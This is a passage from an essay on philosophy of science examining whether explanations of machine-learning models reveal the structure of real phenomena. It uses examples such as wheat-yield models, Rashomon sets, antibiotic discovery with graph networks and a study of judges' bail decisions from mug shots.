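Their reply treats reliability as matching outcomes, but Durán requires more. One of Durán's examples is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of others. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of the photographs correctly, although AUC measures how well a network ranks them. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that its outputs justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions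 that the network ignores.

Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence of reliability: technical performance, acceptance after testing and debate among scientists, and the use of scientific knowledge, such as theories and causal structures, in building the algorithm. Calling a model reliable in this sense may already imply something about how the phenomenon works, but that part of the evidence comes from science outside the model, as Oh and Jin say it must.

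Durán has also changed the definition of reliability. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) used a frequentist definition, on which a reliable algorithm is usually right. In the 2025 version, Durán prefers a propensity definition, which includes how the algorithm would do in suitable cases that have not come up. The X-ray network that relies on positioning has a perfect record, but it would fail on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. By the newer definition it may be unreliable, which would make the first premise false, but nobody could discover this from its record.

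### Causal assumptions built into the model

Researchers can also bring structure into the argument by allowing only models that share the phenomenon's causal organisation. An agronomist who knew that rain affects wheat only through soil moisture could build a network that first estimates soil moisture from rainfall and then predicts yield from that estimate. A faithful explanation of this network would describe something true of wheat.

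Oh and Jin reply that the agronomist supplied this structure herself when she designed the network. The constraint also does not determine finer detail. The network could compute soil moisture in a way unrelated to how water moves through soil, and she could prevent this only by specifying the whole mechanism, which would leave nothing to discover.

The constraint is an outside premise, but assumptions and data together can yield conclusions that neither yields alone. For example, Cranmer and colleagues assumed that the influences of separate particles add up, and their graph network learned from data how each force depends on distance.

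Scientists can also learn something about structure without knowing every detail. Finding that rain helps wheat only by moistening the soil would be a discovery about the mechanism, even if nobody knew how roots take up water.

### Training on data from experiments

The agronomist could also collect different data. Suppose she irrigates half of her plots, chosen at random, and trains a network on the yields. If the network predicts the yields correctly, the difference between its predictions with and without irrigation is the effect of irrigation. If farmers had chosen which fields to irrigate, they might have chosen the ones with the best soil, and the difference could be partly due to soil.

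Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, work out when a measure of a model's reliance on an input has a causal meaning. They define model reliance as

$$MR(h) = \frac{\text{expected error of } h \text{ after scrambling the input}}{\text{expected error of } h}$$

where scrambling means shuffling the input's values across cases, as in permutation importance. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference. For a yes-or-no treatment and squared error, they prove that the optimal predictor's reliance depends on the treatment's causal effects if two conditions hold. Among cases alike in the other inputs, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it, and some must get it while others do not.

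For example, suppose irrigation adds 2 tonnes to every plot's yield and the remaining noise has variance 1. Scrambling gives half the plots the wrong irrigation value, which adds 4 to their squared error. The average squared error rises from 1 to 3, so the reliance is 3. Randomly assigning irrigation ensures that both conditions hold. If farmers choose which fields to irrigate, the researcher has to argue for the conditions from what she knows about farming.

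This is an exception to Oh and Jin's claim that the reliability score never takes the phenomenon's structure as an input. Their definition of structure includes counterfactual organisation, and a score based on randomised plots measures how well the network predicts the effects of changing the irrigation. The scientist does bring the randomisation from outside, as they could reply, but she then learns part of the structure from the score and the explanation, because both now concern the results of interventions.

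Experiments of this kind cannot fully show how the phenomenon works. The network that multiplies water by nitrogen and the network that squares their sum and difference would make the same predictions for every experiment on water and nitrogen. To rule out the squaring, the agronomist would need to study the intermediate steps, for instance by measuring the plants as they grow.

### Many models that predict equally well

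So far the agronomist has had one network to explain. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often predict the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models in a class H whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

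$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{h \in H : \mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(h_{\text{ref}})] + \varepsilon\}$$

Here L is the error measure and h_ref is usually a model known to predict well.

Models in the set can rank inputs differently. Suppose that rainfall and nitrogen, measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of 0.9. Yield, measured from its average, is half of each plus noise with a variance of 1. Three models then have these errors and reliances:

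| Model | Mean squared error | Reliance on rainfall | Reliance on nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × rainfall | 1.05 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.95 × nitrogen | 1.05 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × nitrogen | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The models' errors differ by less than 5%, and with data from a few hundred fields the agronomist might not be able to tell which model is best. Yet one model ignores nitrogen and another ignores rainfall. Even if she explained her chosen model faithfully, her conclusions about what affects wheat could depend on which model she chose.

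Fisher and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in the set, a range they call model class reliance. In this example, reliance on rainfall runs from about 1 to 2.8 among linear models whose error is within 0.05 of the best. The range is wide because either input can largely replace the other. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which scrambles rainfall only among fields with the same nitrogen level.

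They applied the method to COMPAS, a secret score that US courts have used. They could not examine COMPAS itself, so they studied how much a large class of models that predicted its scores well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. This assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Because the models are surrogates for COMPAS, the result is about how a black box produces its scores, not about crime itself.

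In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) looked at whether explanation methods reveal such differences between models. They trained 85 models on Californian house prices and 85 on ratings of red wine, and kept those with errors within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then checked whether each method ranked the same feature first for the same case in different models. With SHAP, pairs of models had different top features 10% of the time for houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, the figures were 3% and almost zero.

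The agreement under LIME could mean that the models rely on the same feature, or that LIME tends to pick the same feature whatever the model does. Spieker and colleagues do not settle which. The disagreements between models under SHAP are not much more informative. If two models have different top features, each should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. This was not the case in 76% of the disagreements for houses and 66% for wine. The 16 models for houses were also all boosted trees, so they were less varied than the original 85.

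### Several mechanistic explanations of one network

Looking inside a single network can also yield more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1, check whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

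Researchers who explain networks in this way follow one of two strategies, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and work out which logical step each of its neurons performs. With this strategy, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

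The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. Researchers test each match by giving those neurons the values they take on another input. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network.

These results create a problem for the second premise, that g faithfully describes h. If two conflicting explanations pass the same test of faithfulness, a scientist who found only one of them might conclude that it describes the structure of the network, and then of the phenomenon. Méloux and colleagues discuss using stricter tests, combining several kinds of evidence, and accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. The last option may suit an engineer but would not help someone who wants to know which algorithm the phenomenon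 follows.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to larger networks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so it provides few tests that could expose a wrong explanation. A task with more possible inputs would provide more tests, but a larger network also contains many more candidate circuits.

### What agreement between models is worth

If every good model in the class relies on rainfall, the agronomist can at least rule out that her explanation is an accident of one training run. She can also say that no model in the class predicts this well without rainfall. This claim is about association and is limited to that class. A model outside it might predict as well using only soil moisture.

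Agreement between models trained on the same data is not independent evidence, because all of them can learn any confound in the data. DeGrave and colleagues' simpler networks did no better in new hospitals than their complicated ones. According to Physics World, the researchers audited hundreds of models and found that the design made little difference. If all of those models had relied on laterality markers, their agreement would have shown only that the markers predicted the diagnosis in the training data.

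Fisher and colleagues hope that at least one good model relies on each input as much as the process that generated the data does. If so, the range of reliance across the set of good models contains the true value, and a narrow range is informative. But whether the set contains such a model depends on the phenomenon and cannot be determined from good predictions.

Disagreement can be more useful, because it shows where to experiment. For a field with rainfall one standard deviation above average and nitrogen one below, the three models in the wheat example predict yields of 0.95, −0.95 and 0 relative to the average. If the two inputs are normally distributed, only about four fields in a million have rainfall that far above their nitrogen, so ordinary records will rarely include one. The agronomist could instead create these conditions on 20 plots chosen at random. The average yield of these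 plots would have a standard error of about 0.22, small enough to tell the three predictions apart.

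## Testing a surrogate's claims on the phenomenon itself

The agronomist could test what the tree implies about wheat by harvesting wet plots with little nitrogen. Neither the tree's fidelity nor the network's accuracy can provide that test. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues argued in 2021 that any surrogate of scientific value has to pass counterfactual tests, meaning tests of what would happen in cases that the data do not contain. Reproducing a model's outputs is not enough, because a surrogate can do that without matching the mechanism behind them.

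Their example is a random forest that learns to predict the area of a rectangle from the lengths of its sides. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict an area larger than any it was trained on. Suppose no training rectangle had a side longer than 10 cm. For a 20 by 20 cm square, the forest predicts at most 100 cm², while a surrogate that multiplies the two sides correctly predicts 400 cm².

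The multiplication rule and the forest give different results for large rectangles, so only a comparison with real rectangles shows that the rule is right. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues overlook Zhou's dilemma by wanting surrogates both to capture a model's behaviour in detail and to extrapolate better than the model.

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues also want a surrogate to describe the quantities that a model computes on the way to its output. For example, a model might use an engineered cell's genes to predict how much of a chemical the cell will make. A surrogate for it might first calculate the rates of certain reactions from the genes, and then calculate the amount of the chemical from those rates. Biologists could measure the reaction rates in real cells, and a surrogate with the right final amount but the wrong rates would fail. A surrogate that goes straight from genes to output gives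 biologists less to check. In 2021 there were few methods for building surrogates that describe these intermediate quantities, and the main success that Pion-Tonachini and colleagues could point to was Cranmer and colleagues' work on extracting formulas from graph networks.

### What different tests can rule out

Suppose again that the agronomist's dry fields all lack nitrogen and yield 3 tonnes per hectare, while her wet fields all have plenty of it and yield 6. The yield might depend only on water, or only on nitrogen. She can predict what each possible test would show in either case.

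| Test | Result if water matters | Result if nitrogen matters |
|---|---|---|
| Compare wet and dry fields in new records from the same region | Wet fields yield 3 tonnes more | Wet fields yield 3 tonnes more |
| Make the same comparison in a region where half the wet fields also lack nitrogen | Wet fields yield 3 tonnes more | Wet fields yield 1.5 tonnes more |
| Raise the rainfall figure in a dry field's record and run the network again | Depends only on the network | Depends only on the network |
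| Irrigate dry fields chosen at random | Yield rises by 3 tonnes | Yield does not change |

New records from the same region can show that the tree's split was an accident of one sample, but they cannot separate the effect of water from that of nitrogen. Records from a new region can do so only to the extent that water and nitrogen are less closely linked there, which the agronomist may not know in advance. A second data set can have the same confound as the first, as patients' positioning was in both X-ray data sets.

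Editing a record changes only the network's input, so the result is no evidence about what wheat needs.

Irrigation is the strongest of the four tests, but irrigation water often carries dissolved nitrogen, so yields could rise even if water made no difference. The agronomist would have to test the water for nitrogen, or add the same amount of nitrogen to the plots she leaves dry. An experiment on the phenomenon shows the effect of everything the experimenter changed, which may be more than she intended.

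### Chemical substructures and antibiotics

Biologists can intervene on bacteria quite easily, by adding a compound to a dish and seeing whether the bacteria still grow. Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises a study in which Wong and colleagues did this after using a neural network. The phenomenon was the ability of chemical compounds to act as antibiotics, and the predictor was a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Wong and colleagues trained it on the results of laboratory experiments, then used it to search more than 12 million compounds for substructures (pieces of molecules) that could account for antibiotic activity.

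They found these pieces using Monte Carlo tree search, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*. Roughly, this search trims a molecule in many different ways and looks for a small piece that the network still scores as active. The result is faithful to the network in one sense, because the piece is enough to get a high score from it. However, another piece of the same molecule might also be enough, just as either the loan applicant's debt or her income was enough for the bank's network to refuse her.

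The search led to a new structural class of compounds. In independent tests, these compounds acted against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including strains resistant to the antibiotic methicillin, and against enterococci resistant to vancomycin. They also worked in infected mice.

These results are much better evidence about bacteria than any score for the network. They are stronger evidence about the compounds than about the substructure, because a compound may kill bacteria, as the network predicted, even if the substructure that the search picked out has nothing to do with it. To test the substructure, chemists would compare molecules that contain it with closely related molecules in which they have altered it. Even a successful comparison would not show how the substructure harms bacteria, and results in mice do not show how well a drug would work in people.

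It is also unclear how much the explanation contributed to the discovery. Stokes and colleagues had earlier found an antibiotic, halicin, with a network that gave no explanations, so a predictor alone can lead to a new drug. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the move from black-box to explainable models a pivotal step. It cites halicin's low similarity to known antibiotics as evidence that the discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation. The similarity was about 0.21 on the Tanimoto scale, which divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. But a low score shows only that halicin is an unusual antibiotic, and it would be the same if the network had also produced a full explanation of its predictions.

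The substructure adds a claim about a whole class of molecules, including ones nobody has made yet. Chemists might have reached the same claim without a network by looking for pieces shared by the active compounds in the original experiments. Running that simpler search on the same data would show whether the network was needed.

### Faces and judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, put the features they extracted from a network through a longer series of tests. The phenomenon was how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. Judges decide within a day or two of the arrest, and by law they should base the decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. In the test data, judges jailed 23.3% of defendants.

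The predictor was a neural network that received only the defendant's mug shot. Its AUC was 0.625, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 0.780 for a model that also used the other information in the records. The network's score was still informative. The share of defendants whom judges jailed differed by 20.4 percentage points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for non-violent and violent crimes.

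Already familiar factors together accounted for 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. These were sex, age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and ordinary people's guesses about whom the judge would jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to know what else the predictions depended on.

Saliency maps did not help. When the researchers tried one on a network that estimated age, it highlighted nearly the whole face, since age shows almost everywhere. Saliency maps also don't show the direction of a feature's effect, so a map can mark a cat's whiskers as important without showing whether longer whiskers would make the animal look more or less like a cat.

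They therefore changed the faces and let people look for the difference. Changing the pixels directly, in whatever way raises the network's prediction fastest, soon produces something that no longer looks like a face. To avoid this, they first trained a generator G to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic mug shot. They then adjusted the list instead of the pixels. In outline, each step is

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z h(G(z))$$

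where h is the network's predicted chance of jail, ∇ gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is a small step size. After many steps, a face with a predicted chance of 13% might become a similar face with a predicted chance of 41%. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this morphing. It can show only differences that the generator is able to draw.

To avoid seeing what they hoped to see in the morphed faces, the researchers paid strangers to interpret them. Each participant saw 50 pairs, guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail, and was told the right answer. At the end, participants described the difference in words.

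Wetzel and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a model has learned a concept people already have in mind and discovering a new one. Ludwig and Mullainathan started with verification. When they morphed faces by predicted age, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. When they then morphed faces by predicted detention, participants began near chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked.

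To find a second feature, the researchers matched each jailed defendant with a released one who looked equally well-groomed and had a similar skin tone. They trained a new network on these pairs and repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was. The network predicted a lower chance of jail for well-groomed people and for people with heavier faces.

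### Comparing the named features with the network and with the judges

To measure fidelity, the researchers had other people rate real mug shots for both features on nine-point scales. Among 9,604 defendants whose photographs the network had not trained on, grooming accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions, heaviness for 3.8%, and the two together for 6%, so a formula with only these two features would be a very poor surrogate for the network. Adding all the familiar features raised the share to only 27%.

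A feature can also be related to the network's predictions but not to what judges do. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that it might be related only to the network's mistakes, so they compared the ratings with the judges' actual decisions for the same defendants. The figures below are changes in percentage points for each extra point on the rating scale.

| Feature | Network's predicted chance of jail | Share that judges jailed |
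|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| Heavy-faced | −1.8 | −2.3 |

Each figure is the slope of a line fitted by least squares, so the difference between the two columns is the slope for the network's error. The differences are 0.3 and 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. The network therefore got the association between each feature and the judges' decisions roughly right, although the two features explain very little of its output. Like Laura's curve for school grades, the ratings can describe averages well without reproducing individual predictions.

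Heaviness still helped to predict the judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for the network's own prediction, but grooming did not. The people who rated the photographs apparently noticed something about heavy faces that the network's prediction only partly captured.

In the wheat table's terms, this is a test on new records from the same region. It makes it unlikely that the finding is an accident of the training sample, but any confound in the county's records would remain. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest searching for further features in other jurisdictions, where they could also repeat this test.

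### Looking for a causal effect

A poorly groomed defendant may also be poor, ill or addicted to drugs, and the judge may know this from other sources. To rule out such explanations, Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests and for how mentally healthy and well-off the defendants looked to people shown their mug shots. Both features were still associated with the judges' decisions. But people can't judge a stranger's income or health very accurately from a photograph, so this kind of control probably removes only part of a confound.

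They then ran an experiment in which participants played the judge and chose which of two synthetic defendants to detain. Each defendant had a random charge and criminal record, and a synthetic mug shot morphed at random towards better or worse grooming, or towards a heavier or thinner face. Participants more often detained defendants with worse records, which suggests that they took the task seriously. With records held equal, they also more often detained the less well-groomed and the thinner-faced. The change in grooming had about as much effect as a difference of 4 percentile points in predicted rearrest risk, and the change in heaviness had about as much as a difference of 6.

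Poverty and illness cannot explain this result, because a synthetic defendant has neither. The experiment also rules out the possibility that well-groomed people do better in court only because they are more confident or speak more persuasively.

The experiment is still an intervention on a substitute for the phenomenon. The participants were not judges, had no real defendant in front of them, and had little to go on besides a photograph and a few facts. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves doubt that the sizes of the effects mean much. Morphing also has the same weakness as irrigation, because making a face look better groomed may change something else that people respond to. The result makes it more plausible that appearance affects judges, but doesn't establish that it does.

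An experiment in real courts could settle the question. In Chicago, defendants appear at some hearings by video while everyone else is in the room, and the court has changed the size of the screens. Researchers could vary the size deliberately to see whether appearance matters more when the judge sees the defendant more clearly. They could also change how well-groomed some defendants are before their hearings. Such experiments are expensive and ethically delicate, and the laboratory result is mainly a reason to think one would still be worth running.

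Even if appearance does affect judges, it would remain to be shown why. They might treat it as a sign of risk, rightly or wrongly. The researchers estimated how strongly judges respond to a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest, and how strongly the network's score is related to actual rearrests. Multiplying the two figures gives the effect that the face would have if judges used it only as an accurate guide to risk:

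$$0.6103 \times 0.6127 \approx 0.37$$

The actual figure is 0.70, so risk would explain only about half of it. This calculation uses rearrests among released defendants, because nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. For risk to explain all of it, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among the jailed as among the released, which Ludwig and Mullainathan consider implausible. They tentatively conclude that judges are making an error. Rearrest records are also an imperfect measure of risk, because the police decide whom to arrest and may share the judges' prejudices.

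### Whether the hypothesis needed the network

Ludwig and Mullainathan showed other participants 50 pairs of real mug shots, paid them a small amount for each correct guess about whom the judge had jailed, and told them the right answer after every pair. These participants were right only 51.4% of the time over the last 40 pairs, compared with 67% for people who had practised on morphed faces.

The gap between 51.4% and 67% exaggerates the benefit of morphing, because the two tasks were not equally hard. The right answer for a morphed pair was the face that the network scored higher, and morphing had made the two scores very different. The right answer for a real pair was the judge's decision, which depends on much besides the face. In a small sample of real mug shots matched for sex and race, the network's own AUC was only 0.576, so someone who had learned to rank faces exactly as the network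 does would have been right on perhaps 58% of real pairs. Participants fell well short of that, so real photographs are probably hard to learn from. A fairer comparison would use real pairs with very different network scores and count the higher-scoring face as the right answer.

Even so, morphing should help, because it can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose people vary in 40 unrelated yes-or-no features, each present in half of people, and only one feature affects judges. Two people chosen at random will differ in about 20 features, so comparing a jailed defendant with a released one leaves about 20 possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong. If the network has learned to use only the relevant feature, an ideal morph changes that feature alone.

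Experienced practitioners did not already know what the network had learned. When the researchers asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on, the staff mentioned defendants' race but nothing else about appearance. Their guesses from real mug shots were about as accurate as the network's predictions but seemed to draw on different information, since combining the two roughly doubled the variation explained. This finding is rough because it rests on only 360 guesses.

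After looking at the photographs, however, a few of these staff mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The hypotheses could therefore have come directly from the data, but the staff had no reason to single out these two features from the many others they mentioned more often.

A good predictor does not always yield a hypothesis. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a network from Pierson and colleagues that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. This implies that the X-rays contain signs of damage that medicine does not yet recognise, but Pierson's team could not isolate those signs, so other researchers had no particular kind of damage to look for.

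Once someone has named a feature, the evidence for it no longer depends on the network. Raters can score the mug shots for grooming, and researchers can compare those scores with court records of whom the judges jailed. The association between grooming and jail would be the same even if the morphed faces had misrepresented the network.
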